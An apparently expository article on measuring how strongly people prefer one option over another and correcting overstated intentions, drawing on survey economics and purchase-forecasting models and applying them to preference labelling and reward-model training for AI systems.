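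The improvement came mainly from households that had said they did not intend to buy a car. Of 300 such households, 180 also gave a zero probability for the next 6, 12 and 24 months, and they bought 8 cars, a rate of 4 per cent. The other 120 gave a higher probability for at least one of those periods and bought 24 cars, a rate of 20 per cent, although both groups had given the same answer in the intentions survey. Among households that had said they would or might buy, the scale predicted purchases no better than the intentions survey.

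The wording of the scale affected the answers. In an earlier trial in a Detroit suburb, only the middle answer, "about even chance (50-50)", had odds attached, and too many people chose it. This peak disappeared when Juster gave every answer its own odds. In another researcher's survey, people rated how definite their plans were on a "Plan-o-meter", but the results were no more informative than those of an ordinary intentions question. Juster thought this was because people without a plan would answer zero whatever their chance of buying.

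Even the improved scale needed correction. The average stated chance of buying a car within six months was 12 per cent, but 17 per cent of households bought one, despite strikes that had made new cars scarce. This was an underestimate, unlike the usual overstatement of buying intentions. The scale also worked less well for household appliances. Juster suspected that a family likely to buy one of several appliances might have given the same high probability for each.

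An AI developer could use the scale to distinguish strong preferences from weak ones among annotators who all prefer A. The question could be about an action that depends on how much the difference matters, such as "What are the chances that you would stop using this assistant if it gave you response B?" Few people would leave because of a spelling mistake, but many might leave because of dangerous medical advice. This would work better than asking how likely A is to be the better response, because an annotator could be 99 per cent sure that A is better even if B's only fault is a spelling mistake. The suggestion is untested, and annotators may be poor at predicting what they would do.

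### Response time

People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for each option builds up, with some random variation, until there is enough to choose one. If A is much better, the evidence for it builds up quickly. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version of this model in which

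score gap = average choice / average response time

Choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B counts as −1. The time excludes whatever people need to read and take in the options.

Response times are most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice. In the units of this model, people choose A 98.2 per cent of the time when the score gap is 2 and 99.8 per cent when it is 3. A developer might need hundreds of labels on a pair to tell these two gaps apart from choices alone. But the average response time falls by almost a third between them, from 0.48 to 0.33. Sawarni and colleagues prove, for a simple class of reward functions, that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially as rewards get larger, while the error with response times grows much more slowly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar model to show that response times can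 help a reward model adapt to a new person when choices alone aren't enough.

These proofs assume that people behave like the model. Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the response times in their experiments, including those for a real collection of AI-generated images. In tests with simulated times, Kaufmann and colleagues' method needed only 61 to 83 per cent as much data as the ordinary one to reach the same performance.

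The method performed poorly with the real response times in MultiPref, even though Kaufmann and colleagues adjusted for differences in annotator speed and text length. They suggest the times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge the responses on several qualities and justify their answers. A simpler task might give better results.

But response time wouldn't solve the problem of the spelling mistake, because it measures how easy a decision is, and some of the most important decisions are hard. Someone can spot a misspelled word at a glance but may need several minutes to discover that a recommended dose is too high. The drift-diffusion model would then treat the preference about spelling as the stronger one.

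### Stated willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of a preference in money. Annotators saw two responses in the labelling software and stated the most they would pay to get the better one. At any higher price, they should prefer to keep the money and accept the worse response.

Five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelance labellers, gave more than 25,000 of these judgements to create the CardinalPrefs dataset. The responses came from a public Anthropic dataset and from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. A full answer to a question about data structures received a high value, 6.34, when the alternative was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. A slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" received a low value, 0.13.

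A reward model can learn from these amounts by minimising

loss = (r_B − r_A − w)²

where w is what the annotator would pay to get B instead of A. If the annotator names $5 and the model's gap is 3, the loss is 4. Training widens the gap until it reaches 5 and then stops. With the ordinary loss, a single label would keep pushing the scores further apart. If several people name different amounts for the same pair, the best-fitting gap is their average.

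Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, a reward model trained this way leads to the best available language model. They assume that people state their true values and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to them.

In their experiments, they applied the squared-error loss to DPO, which took less compute than training a separate reward model. They compared this version, which they call cardinal DPO, with ordinary DPO.

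In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts. Labellers chose the better response to each prompt and said how much they would pay for it. They then said which model they preferred overall. A method was counted as right if it favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other. Cardinal DPO was right in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3 per cent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where Cardinal DPO was right in 44 and ordinary DPO in 16. These counts overlap because both methods were right when the labeller liked the models equally.

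This is good evidence that the amounts at least partly reflect how people make trade-offs. But the same labellers gave the amounts and the overall verdicts, so those who had just put a high price on one answer may have chosen the model that gave it to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that gave promising results, which may have made the difference look larger than it is.

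A second experiment replaced people with a reward model whose scores served as the true values. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact differences between scores, and ordinary DPO only from which score was higher. Cardinal DPO scored 50 per cent higher on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO after more than 14,000. This shows how useful preference strength could be if annotators reported it perfectly.

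The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on CardinalPrefs itself. The table shows how often each version ranked the two responses in a test pair in the same order as the labeller.

| Test pairs | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
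| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal DPO prioritises important improvements, while ordinary DPO gives too much weight to style. The pattern fits that explanation, but when all pairs counted equally, neither version did much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The results also depended heavily on β, which controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO ranked 65 per cent of pairs correctly and ordinary DPO 50 per cent. At β = 0.25, both fell to 34 per cent, well below chance. Cardinal DPO was never worse than ordinary DPO on the unweighted score or on either weighted score, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

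### Whether the stated amounts measure value

The labellers never had to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum say that real payments would be ideal but difficult to arrange for language models, and they cite a meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that stated and real amounts don't differ greatly. That is a generous reading, since the median overstatement there was 35 per cent and the average was much higher.

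Several of the evaluations can't detect this problem because they treat the stated amounts as correct. Cardinal DPO predicted the amounts in a held-out set with 55.9 per cent lower squared error than ordinary DPO. This shows that the amounts weren't just noise, but ordinary DPO had not been trained on any amounts. If labellers consistently overvalued confident answers, a model that learned to do the same would also have a low error. The payment-weighted score in the table has the same weakness. Even the simulated experiment wasn't fully independent, because the reward model that supplied the true values had been fine-tuned on CardinalPrefs.

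Cardinal DPO still did better than ordinary DPO, by 3 percentage points, when measured with Claude's importance ratings, which don't use the payments. It also did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, winning 5.9 per cent of comparisons against 3.8 per cent for ordinary DPO. These are the better tests of whether payments help in training, although they measure the judgement of other AI models rather than what users would pay.

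The labels may also be unreliable. On a small set of shared pairs, the labellers agreed about 67 per cent of the time. They could earn bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say. The dataset also mixes two kinds of number, because some labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the amounts vary. If a labeller exaggerates by doubling every amount, the standard deviation also doubles, so the division cancels the exaggeration. This also makes dollar amounts comparable with relative values, and a rich labeller's amounts comparable with a poor one's. But it can also remove real differences. Only one person labelled each training pair, so if one labeller got most of the dangerous medical answers,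 dividing by the standard deviation would make those answers seem less important. Assigning pairs at random would largely prevent this.

If people exaggerate more about valuable improvements than about minor ones, they can rank two models in the wrong order, and dividing all the amounts by the same number won't correct it. Suppose model A offers one improvement worth $10 and model B offers three worth $4 each, so B is better by $2. If labellers double every amount, A's total is $20 and B's is $24, so B still ranks higher. But if they value the $4 improvements correctly and say $15 for the $10 one, A's total is $3 higher than B's.

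Findings on hypothetical payments differ on how much overstatement grows with value, and the research didn't cover AI responses. So a developer would have to compare stated and real payments for both minor and major improvements. If labellers overstate both by the same factor, the stated amounts can still guide trade-offs. If the factor is larger for major improvements, a reward model trained on the stated amounts will give those improvements too much weight.

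## Reducing overstatement while labels are collected

If people exaggerate when they state a preference, a developer can correct the answers afterwards or try to collect better ones. Economists have tested several ways of getting better answers in surveys that ask what people would pay. Most need only a paragraph of text or one extra question, so an annotation team could try them cheaply. The results are mixed. The technique with the best record is asking people how sure they are, which helps researchers decide which answers to discount but doesn't change the first answers people give.

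These techniques target people who say yes too often or name too large an amount. An annotator who picks one of two responses can do neither. The nearest equivalents are overrating the strength of a preference and favouring responses for a feature such as length, so an annotation team would have to rewrite the techniques to address those.

### Warning people about exaggeration

Economists call this kind of warning cheap talk. *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* (Loomis, 2014) describes the version Cummings and Taylor introduced in 1999. They told respondents that people in past surveys had overstated what they would pay, and asked them to answer as if they were spending their own money.

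In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) combined 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20 per cent on average. Whether that is the right amount depends on the size of the bias. A 20 per cent cut leaves values 8 per cent too high if people overstate by 35 per cent, the median in Murphy and colleagues' data, and 3 per cent too low if they overstate by 21 per cent, Schmidt and Bijmolt's average. Cheap talk worked better where the bias was larger and where the script reminded people of their budget and of other things they could buy. Of eight estimates that Loomis tabulated, three showed cheap talk eliminating the bias, three reducing it, one having no effect and one overcorrecting.

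Cheap talk, a warning that people tend to overstate, did little to reduce overstatement in an experiment at the University of Kentucky (Penn and Hu, 2018, *Comparing Hypothetical Bias Mitigation Techniques*). The researchers gave students $5 for taking part and asked them about donating $1, $2 or $3 of it to battery recycling. One group decided about a real donation. The other three answered hypothetically: one with no extra text, one after a warning that students tend to overstate, and one after a message that the university's recycling service expected to use the results.

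| Share who said yes | $1 | $2 | $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real donation | 32.0% | 32.6% | 19.0% |
| Hypothetical, no extra text | 66.7% | 40.6% | 46.0% |
| Hypothetical, with warning | 55.6% | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| Hypothetical, with message about use | 52.2% | 45.5% | 57.1% |

Averaged over the three amounts, 28 per cent of students agreed to give real money, while 51 to 53 per cent of each hypothetical group said they would. Students given the warning said yes less often at $1 and more often at $2 and $3. Each percentage comes from roughly 70 students, so differences of up to about 16 points could be due to chance.

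An annotation team could warn annotators about a distortion it has already measured. For example, it could tell them that in earlier projects, annotators often chose the longer answer even when it contained a mistake that the shorter one avoided. If nobody has measured the distortion, a warning may create one in the other direction, because annotators may start to penalise every long answer. A warning that people overuse "much better" would be less useful, because making everyone equally restrained wouldn't change how the responses rank.

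The warning's effect may also wear off. In choice experiments, people who have just read a warning pay more attention to price, but after several more choices they behave like people who never saw it. Annotators label hundreds of pairs, so a team would probably have to repeat the warning and check whether it still works late in a session.

### Asking for an oath

Some researchers ask participants to sign a statement before they answer. In the version Loomis quotes, participants swear on their honour to "tell the truth and always provide honest answers" throughout the experiment.

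In *Preference Elicitation under Oath*, Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2009) tested an oath in auctions where the experimenters assigned each bidder a value for the item, so the right bid was known. Bidders under oath in a hypothetical auction bid more accurately than bidders in a real-money auction without the oath. In another set of auctions, people bid to protect dolphins, and the oath made both very high bids and zero bids less common. *Referenda Under Oath* (2016) reports that people who signed an oath were significantly less likely to vote for a public good in a hypothetical referendum.

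The wording of an honesty oath matters. IESE Insight, a business school publication, describes an experiment in which people earned money from a sorting task and then declared their income for tax. On average, they declared 86 per cent of what they had earned. Honesty oaths raised this by 3.9 percentage points on average, and an oath to report the income from that particular task raised it by 8.5 points. This suggests that annotators should promise something specific, such as to read both responses to the end and check any factual claim that decides the choice.

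An oath can also make answers worse. Chopra and Vossler (2024) found in *Are we doing more harm than good?* that an oath lowered willingness to pay in a hypothetical setting but raised it by more than 30 per cent when people really had to pay. Preference labels fall between these settings because they affect the model but usually not the annotator, so it is hard to predict which way an oath would move them. A general promise of honesty also wouldn't help when an annotator misses a false claim, because that annotator is already being honest.

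People sometimes adjust their answers to look good. Researchers can avoid this by asking what other people would pay, which eliminated the bias in two laboratory experiments that Loomis reviews. Similarly, an annotator who feels obliged to choose the more high-minded response might answer more candidly if asked which one most users would choose. But the developer would then be collecting guesses about users, which may be wrong for other reasons.

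### Telling people that their answers count

Economists call a survey consequential if respondents believe their answers could affect what happens to them. Loomis lists three conditions, taken from Carson and Groves, under which people should have a reason to answer truthfully. The survey must be able to affect the respondent's future, the question must offer only two options, and payment must be compulsory for everyone if the proposal goes ahead.

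Surveys about local referendums can meet these conditions, and some have been accurate. In a Massachusetts vote on using a property tax to pay for open space and historic preservation, 53.5 per cent voted yes, compared with 50.7 per cent in a survey. Among respondents who thought the survey was consequential, the figure was 57.4 per cent, slightly further from the result.

In Kentucky too, students who thought Penn and Hu's survey was likely to shape future recycling initiatives said yes more often than their group as a whole, in all four groups and at all three donation amounts. They may simply have cared more about recycling. But supporters also have a reason to exaggerate when a donation is hypothetical, because saying yes may help start the programme and commits them to nothing. People can also have the opposite incentive. In a survey about deer and elk hunting licences, hunters understated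 their willingness to pay by about 50 per cent, perhaps because they feared higher fees.

*Efficacy of hypothetical bias mitigation techniques* (Penn, Hu and Ye, 2024) compared real and hypothetical answers about battery recycling containers in the United States and China. Neither a warning nor a message about consequences reduced hypothetical bias in either country.

The counterpart in annotation is to tell annotators that their labels will train a model. This meets only one of the three conditions, since the annotator has two options but usually won't use the model and pays nothing either way. It can also encourage annotators to teach the model instead of reporting what they prefer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites research in which people who believed they were shaping a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms they wanted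 it to have. A developer may want that on safety questions, but it makes the labels a poorer record of what users like. The approach makes more sense when employees label responses for an assistant they will have to use themselves.

### Making people pay

Real payment directly addresses the cause of hypothetical bias. Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A de-biased direct question approach to measuring consumers' willingness to pay*, recommend it where feasible. Their benchmark is the common design with a randomly drawn price, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Suppose a participant has $5 and values a mug at $3, and the price can fall anywhere between $0 and $5. If they state a maximum of $3 and the experimenter draws $2, they buy the mug for $2. If the experimenter draws $4, they keep the $5 and don't get the mug.

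The best answer is $3. Saying $4 makes a difference only if the price falls between $3 and $4, in which case the participant pays more than the mug is worth to them. Saying $2 makes a difference only if the price falls between $2 and $3, in which case they miss a bargain. On average, a participant who says $3 gains 90 cents from the procedure, compared with 80 cents for saying either $2 or $4 and 50 cents for saying $5. If every price is equally likely, the average cost of misstating is

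average loss = (stated value − true value)² / (2 × width of the price range)

Small errors therefore cost very little. Someone who says $3.30 loses less than a cent on average, so they have little reason to be precise or chance to learn from experience. In experiments where the researcher knows the true value, people misstate it, and the range of possible prices affects how far off they are.

Asking people to bid does little to reduce overstatement when no real money is involved. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a meta-analysis of 131 studies, found that auctions did not reduce hypothetical bias much compared with conventional methods such as a referendum vote.

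For AI responses, a labeller could bid on help with their own work. Suppose a labeller is given $5 and needs a spreadsheet for a household budget, and two models each build one. The labeller tries both, prefers A and says they would pay up to 80 cents to get A instead of B. If the drawn price is 50 cents, they get A and keep $4.50. If it is $1.20, they get B and keep the full $5. To limit the cost, the developer could collect bids on ten such comparisons, then choose one at random and carry out only that one. It would then pay each labeller at most $5 instead of $50.

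This design is untested and has some obvious problems. Nobody would pay for a short answer after reading it, so the design would suit spreadsheets, code and other files that the software can withhold after a trial. Labellers might also refuse to pay much for a response that they could get free from another chatbot. Loomis notes a similar effect in experiments, where the market price of a similar product can limit what people offer. Payment also can't reveal the value of something the labeller hasn't noticed, so if neither of two spreadsheets shows any sign of its mistakes, labellers will bid according to the layout.

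Hofstetter and colleagues list further drawbacks of real-payment methods that apply to any product. The methods take respondents longer to understand, cost more and may require personal data, which European privacy law makes harder to collect. They also require a product that exists, but a developer comparing AI responses already has the responses.

### Asking how sure people are

In a certainty follow-up, people answer the main question and then say how sure they are. In Kentucky, for example, students who gave a hypothetical yes could then say they were not sure, probably sure or definitely sure. Other surveys use a scale of up to 10. The researcher then counts a yes as a no if the person's certainty falls below a cutoff.

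To choose the cutoff, the researcher needs a comparable group that faced the real decision. Suppose that 60 per cent of people say yes hypothetically and 30 per cent pay when the choice is real. With invented figures, the possible cutoffs might give these results:

| Lowest certainty that counts as yes | Share counted as yes |
|---|---|
| Any | 60% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 40% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 10 | 18% |

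A cutoff of 9 comes closest to the real figure. A cutoff of 10 overcorrects, because some people who aren't completely certain would still pay. Even at 9, only the totals are close, and the 28 per cent who gave confident answers may not be the same kind of people as the 30 per cent who pay.

Penn, Jiang and Hu (2025) provide the broadest direct comparison in *The Efficacy of Seven Hypothetical Bias Mitigation Methods*. They tested a certainty follow-up, cheap talk, an oath, priming people to be honest, repeated reminders that they could opt out, a default and an "unsure" option. They compared each with an ordinary hypothetical question and with real incentives. Only the certainty follow-up eliminated the bias. The default had some success, and the other five had much less.

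These results are less favourable than those of the 2018 meta-analysis, which found that cheap talk, consequentiality and certainty follow-ups all significantly reduced the bias. The newer experiment deserves more weight for ranking the techniques because it tests them all against the same real decision, whereas meta-analyses have to compare studies of different products and people. Research that pools many certainty studies also finds that the follow-up reduces stated values more than cheap talk does, and that it can remove the bias completely or overcorrect.

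The main risk is that the rule changes yes to no but never no to yes, so it can only lower the total, even if there was no overstatement. When Chopra and Vossler applied the usual cutoffs to people making real payments, where there was no hypothetical bias to remove, estimated willingness to pay fell substantially. A cutoff that works in one place may also fail in another. In the comparison of the United States and China, the follow-up could overcorrect, especially for the Chinese sample. In Kentucky, the adjustment was too small. It lowered the share of yes answers at $1 from 66.7 to 59.7 per cent, but only 32.0 per cent of students agreed to a real donation.

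### Unsure choices between two responses

A certainty question transfers easily to AI labels, but the rule for recoding the answers doesn't. An unsure yes to a purchase can become a no. If an annotator picks A and isn't sure, recoding the label as B would record a preference that they never expressed. The developer can treat the choice as a tie or as a soft label, which gives part of the label to each response. If t is the share given to A, the loss becomes

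loss = −t × log P(A over B) − (1 − t) × log P(B over A)

An ordinary label for A has t = 1. A tie has t = 0.5 and pulls the two scores together. A soft label with t = 0.7 pulls the gap between them towards log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and has no further effect once the gap reaches that value.

Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators pick A, 30 of them unsure, and that 30 pick B, 10 of them unsure. The developer's rule for the 40 unsure choices changes the best-fitting gap:

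| Rule for unsure choices | Total for A and B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in full | 70 and 30 | 0.85 |
| Drop them | 40 and 20 | 0.69 |
| Give 0.7 to the chosen response | 64 and 36 | 0.58 |
| Count them as ties | 60 and 40 | 0.41 |

A developer could measure the share instead of guessing it, by giving some unsure annotators more time and better information and asking them to choose again. If 60 per cent repeat their original choice, 0.6 is a reasonable soft label for similar cases. If only half do, the original choices were no more informative than ties.

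All this assumes that people are less sure when they are wrong, which may not be true when they judge AI responses. Suppose response B is fluent but contains a false claim. Of 100 annotators, 60 pick B, and 50 of those are sure. The other 40 pick A because something in B looks wrong, but 30 of them are unsure because they can't check it. Without adjustment, B leads by 0.41. If the developer turns unsure choices into ties, B leads by 0.85, which roughly doubles the error. A certainty question is safer for matters of taste, or after a trial has shown that confident annotators are right more often on that kind of task.

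### Training people to answer as the model assumes

A developer can also change how annotators choose their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests this in a computer game where players drive a vehicle to a destination. They lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin and gain 50 for arriving. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short routes.

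Annotators can sensibly compare the routes in at least two ways. They can add up the points collected along each route, which the paper calls partial return, or judge how far each route's decisions fell short of the best available ones, which it calls regret. Someone who wins the lottery has a good result, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. If annotators judge decisions but the learning algorithm is designed for annotators who add up points, it will interpret their labels incorrectly.

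The researchers first showed people either the partial return or the regret of each route. With about 40 people in each group, both quantities moved choices significantly towards the matching rule. Ordinary annotation couldn't use this method, because it requires knowing the true rewards. The more practical experiments had only ten people per group, who learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then labelled routes. Training also moved their choices towards the intended rule, but the reward functions learned from their labels improved only with training on regret. Those based on partial return did comparatively poorly.

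When other participants trained on one game and labelled routes in another, training on partial return still shifted their choices, but training on regret didn't. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired participants. Rewards learned from both groups' labels nevertheless improved.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" didn't move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question designed to favour a third rule significantly moved choices towards regret instead. A team that rewrites its question should therefore test how the new wording affects people's choices, even if the wording seems clear.

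These were comparisons of routes. The rules mostly lead to the same judgment when an annotator judges a single chatbot reply. The distinction matters more for AI agents that take many steps. For example, an annotator might have to compare a coding agent that succeeded by luck with one that worked carefully and failed.

### What annotators believe about the AI

Annotators may also consider what the AI will do with their advice. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if annotators choose it and the trained car drives imperfectly, the car may go over the cliff.

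The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect labels by showing two groups of people different videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group saw it drive well, the other saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed inattentive participants and balanced the groups.

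People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group without a video didn't differ significantly from either group. The analysis used only answers people gave with extremely high confidence, so it doesn't show how the videos affected less certain choices.

In a separate simulation, the researchers varied how often an agent acted at random and how often the simulated labeller thought it did. Accurate beliefs gave the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. At the remaining level, where the agent acted at random 10 per cent of the time, it did better when the labeller assumed it never acted at random.

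A team could show annotators a random sample of a coding agent's recent work, including failures, before asking whether the agent should attempt a large change or a small one. Dandekar and colleagues recommend updating such samples as training proceeds. They also distinguish informing annotators from manipulating them. Showing representative behaviour informs annotators, while hiding the failures would steer their labels towards the answer the developer wants.

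### Whether training measures preferences or shapes them

All these techniques change people's answers, but the new answers may not be better than the old ones. The driving-game researchers say they change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is convincing in the game because the researchers set the rewards and could check the labels against them. There is no similar scoring system for kind advice or good poems. If a developer trains annotators to prefer short poems, their labels will become more consistent and the reward model will predict them more accurately, whether or not readers like short poems.

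Training that tells annotators a claim is false, or that an agent often fails at large edits, gives them a fact they can use however they like, while telling them to judge accuracy before style sets a criterion. A developer may set one, but should then describe the labels as judgements of accuracy, not as what people prefer. Practice examples with approved answers go further, because annotators may learn to reproduce the developer's taste. A warning can also have uneven effects. When Chopra and Vossler used a cheap-talk warning with people who faced real consequences, average willingness to pay didn't change, but a stark difference appeared between men and women.

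A developer can test an intervention by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the annotators and having both halves label the same pairs. The developer should then compare each half's labels with data from another source, such as users' ratings after they have acted on the advice. If the labels from the half that received the intervention predict those ratings better, the intervention has made the labels a better measure of what users value. If the annotators in that half only agree with each other more, they may just have learned the same rule.

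## Correcting stated intentions with records of behaviour

Better questions narrow the gap between what people say and what they do, but rarely close it. To correct for the rest, purchase forecasters use a calibration sample to estimate how answers relate to later purchases, then apply that relationship to new answers. The simplest method needs one multiplication per answer, while the most elaborate described here has about 25 parameters. The elaborate methods need more data and haven't always forecast better.

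### Conversion rates for each answer

The simplest correction takes the share of people who gave each answer, multiplies it by the share of such people who bought in the past, and adds up the results:

forecast = sum over all answers of (share giving the answer × conversion rate)

Here is an example with invented figures.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Conversion rate | Expected buyers, as a share of all respondents |
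|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 20% | 75% | 15.0% |
| Probably will buy | 35% | 25% | 8.8% |
| May or may not buy | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Probably will not buy | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Definitely will not buy | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |

The forecast is that 27 per cent will buy, about half the 55 per cent that a firm would expect if it counted everyone in the top two rows as a customer.

This method doesn't require a theory of why people's behaviour differs from their stated intentions. The purchase rates reflect the combined effect of all the causes, such as exaggeration, job loss and impulse buying. They can lower a forecast, or raise it when most buyers had no plan to buy.

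For an existing product, the rates can come from an earlier survey. For a new one, Armstrong and colleagues say that forecasters can use rates from similar products or an industry norm, and that Jamieson and Bass described several such norms in 1989. ACNielsen's BASES is one of the best-known forecasting systems. According to MarketingProfs, it predicts that 75 per cent of people who tick the top answer will buy, and its rates come from earlier studies that tracked what respondents bought.

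Other rules of thumb give different results. Nulink Analytics (2018) suggests a 70 per cent chance of purchase for "definitely" and 30 per cent for "probably". An example in the documentation of Q Research Software uses 100 per cent, 50 per cent and 0 per cent for all other answers. With the survey answers in the table, Nulink's weights give a forecast of 24.5 per cent and Q's give 37.5 per cent. A firm that uses one of these rules without checking it against its own kind of product could therefore get a forecast that is wrong by half.

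Giving the lower answers no weight is especially doubtful. Walton College's *Do Survey Response Scales Accurately Measure Customer Intentions?* summarises research in which people took "unlikely" to mean a higher chance than analysts might assume, and "likely" a lower one. In the table, the bottom three answers contribute more than 3 of the 27 percentage points.

A market researcher writing for Greenbook objects, more basically, that purchase-intention questions don't make people choose between brands. Respondents can say they will definitely buy each of four toothpastes, but someone who buys one gives up the others. Conversion rates can correct for this on average, but only while the number of competing brands stays about the same. Pairwise labels avoid this problem because the annotator has to choose.

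### How many people to follow up

A forecast made with conversion rates has two sources of random error, because both the survey and the record of purchases cover a limited number of people. Mullet and Karson (1985), in *Analysis of Purchase Intent Scales Weighted by Probability of Actual Purchase*, showed how to include purchase records, which usually come from diaries, when calculating the standard error. For a single product, a simple version is

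variance = [sum of (share × rate²) − forecast²] / n + [sum of (share² × rate × (1 − rate))] / m

where n is the number of people surveyed and m is the number followed up for each answer. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose the firm in the example surveyed 1,000 people and estimated the conversion rate for each answer from 100 earlier customers. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95 per cent range runs from about 23 to 31 per cent. Surveying 10,000 people instead hardly narrows the range. Keeping the survey at 1,000 people but following up 1,000 customers per answer narrows it to between 25 and 29 per cent. An AI developer with plenty of labels but few records of what users did later would likewise gain more from extra records than from extra labels.

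Forecasters with few records can also group several answers together. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Morwitz and Schmittlein that improved its forecasts by using one purchase rate for people who intended to buy and another for everyone else. Each rate then came from more people, but the forecast no longer distinguished firm intentions from vague ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' own comparison, two groups worked better than ten for French cars, but separate rates for all five answers worked slightly better for American wireless subscriptions.

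### Morrison's model

In 1979, Donald Morrison published a model to explain why purchase rates differ from stated intentions. It allows for unreliable answers and for intentions that change after the survey. It also allows for bias, since people may on average overstate or understate how likely they are to buy.

Morrison treats a person's true intention as a probability of buying. On a scale with n steps, the answer behaves as if the person tossed a coin n times, with that probability of heads each time, and reported the number of heads. True intentions vary across the population according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). If someone's answer is x, the best estimate of their true intention is

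estimated true intention = (a + x) / (a + b + n)

On a 10-step scale with the invented values a = 1 and b = 3, the average true intention is 0.25. Someone who answers 10 has an estimated true intention of 11/14, or 0.79, and someone who answers 0 has one of 1/14, or 0.07. Both estimates are closer to the average than the answers are, because extreme answers are partly due to chance.

The model then supposes that some people change their minds. With probability c, a person's old intention is replaced by a new one drawn at random from the same population, so its expected value is the average. Finally, the model subtracts a constant bias from everyone:

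chance of buying = (1 − c) × estimated true intention + c × average − bias

If c is 0.3 and the bias is 0.05, the top answer gives 0.7 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.05, or about 0.575. The bottom answer gives 0.075. Each step up the scale adds 5 percentage points, half as much as on the raw scale.

A forecaster can estimate a and b from the spread of answers, but needs purchase records for c and the bias. If purchases rise by 5 points for each step, and a + b + n is 14, then (1 − c)/14 must be 0.05, which makes c 0.3. The bias follows from the overall level of purchases. Armstrong and colleagues note that Morrison meant the model to describe the relationship, not to forecast, because it needs data on the purchases themselves. They made it into a forecasting method by estimating the bias from the previous period:

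share who buy this year = average intention this year − last year's bias

The formula omits the other two adjustments because they cancel out in the total. In the example, adjusting for unreliable answers and changed intentions brings individual estimates closer together but leaves the average at 25 per cent. Subtracting the bias then lowers the average to 20 per cent. In a reward model, the constant bias cancels out instead, because only differences between scores matter.

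Kalwani and Silk corrected a small error in one of Morrison's equations and tested the model in two ways. The first test needed no purchase data. If the model is right, two answers from the same person should have a correlation of n/(a + b + n), which is 0.71 in the example. In a small study, they asked people twice about new product concepts on a seven-point scale, and the reliability of the answers was consistent with the model.

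The second test compared intentions with purchases. Morrison's formula, with its constant bias, predicts the straight line that purchases of durable goods follow, but it can't produce the threshold in purchases of packaged goods. For those, *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* suggests joining two straight lines with different slopes. Using a single line instead can cause large errors. Suppose the share of people who buy rises by 1 percentage point per step up to step 7 and by 10 points per step after that, reaching 37 per cent at step 10. A single line from the bottom to the top of the scale would predict that 26 per cent of people at step 7 will buy, when only 7 per cent do.

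### Letting intenders and non-intenders change at different rates

In Morrison's model, everyone is equally likely to change their mind. But someone who plans to buy a car may be more likely to do so than someone who doesn't plan to buy one. *Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures* (Bemmaor, 1995) therefore gives intenders and non-intenders separate probabilities of changing their minds. This can explain why the average intention overstates purchases when intenders change their minds more often and understates them when non-intenders do, even if nobody exaggerates.

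In the version that Armstrong and colleagues used for forecasting,

share who buy = M × [1 + (c_non − c_int) × D × U]

M is the average true intention and U is the share of true non-intenders. Non-intenders change with probability c_non and intenders with probability c_int. D measures how far apart people's intentions are. It is near 0 if everyone has about the same chance of buying and near 1 if almost everyone is certain to buy or certain not to.

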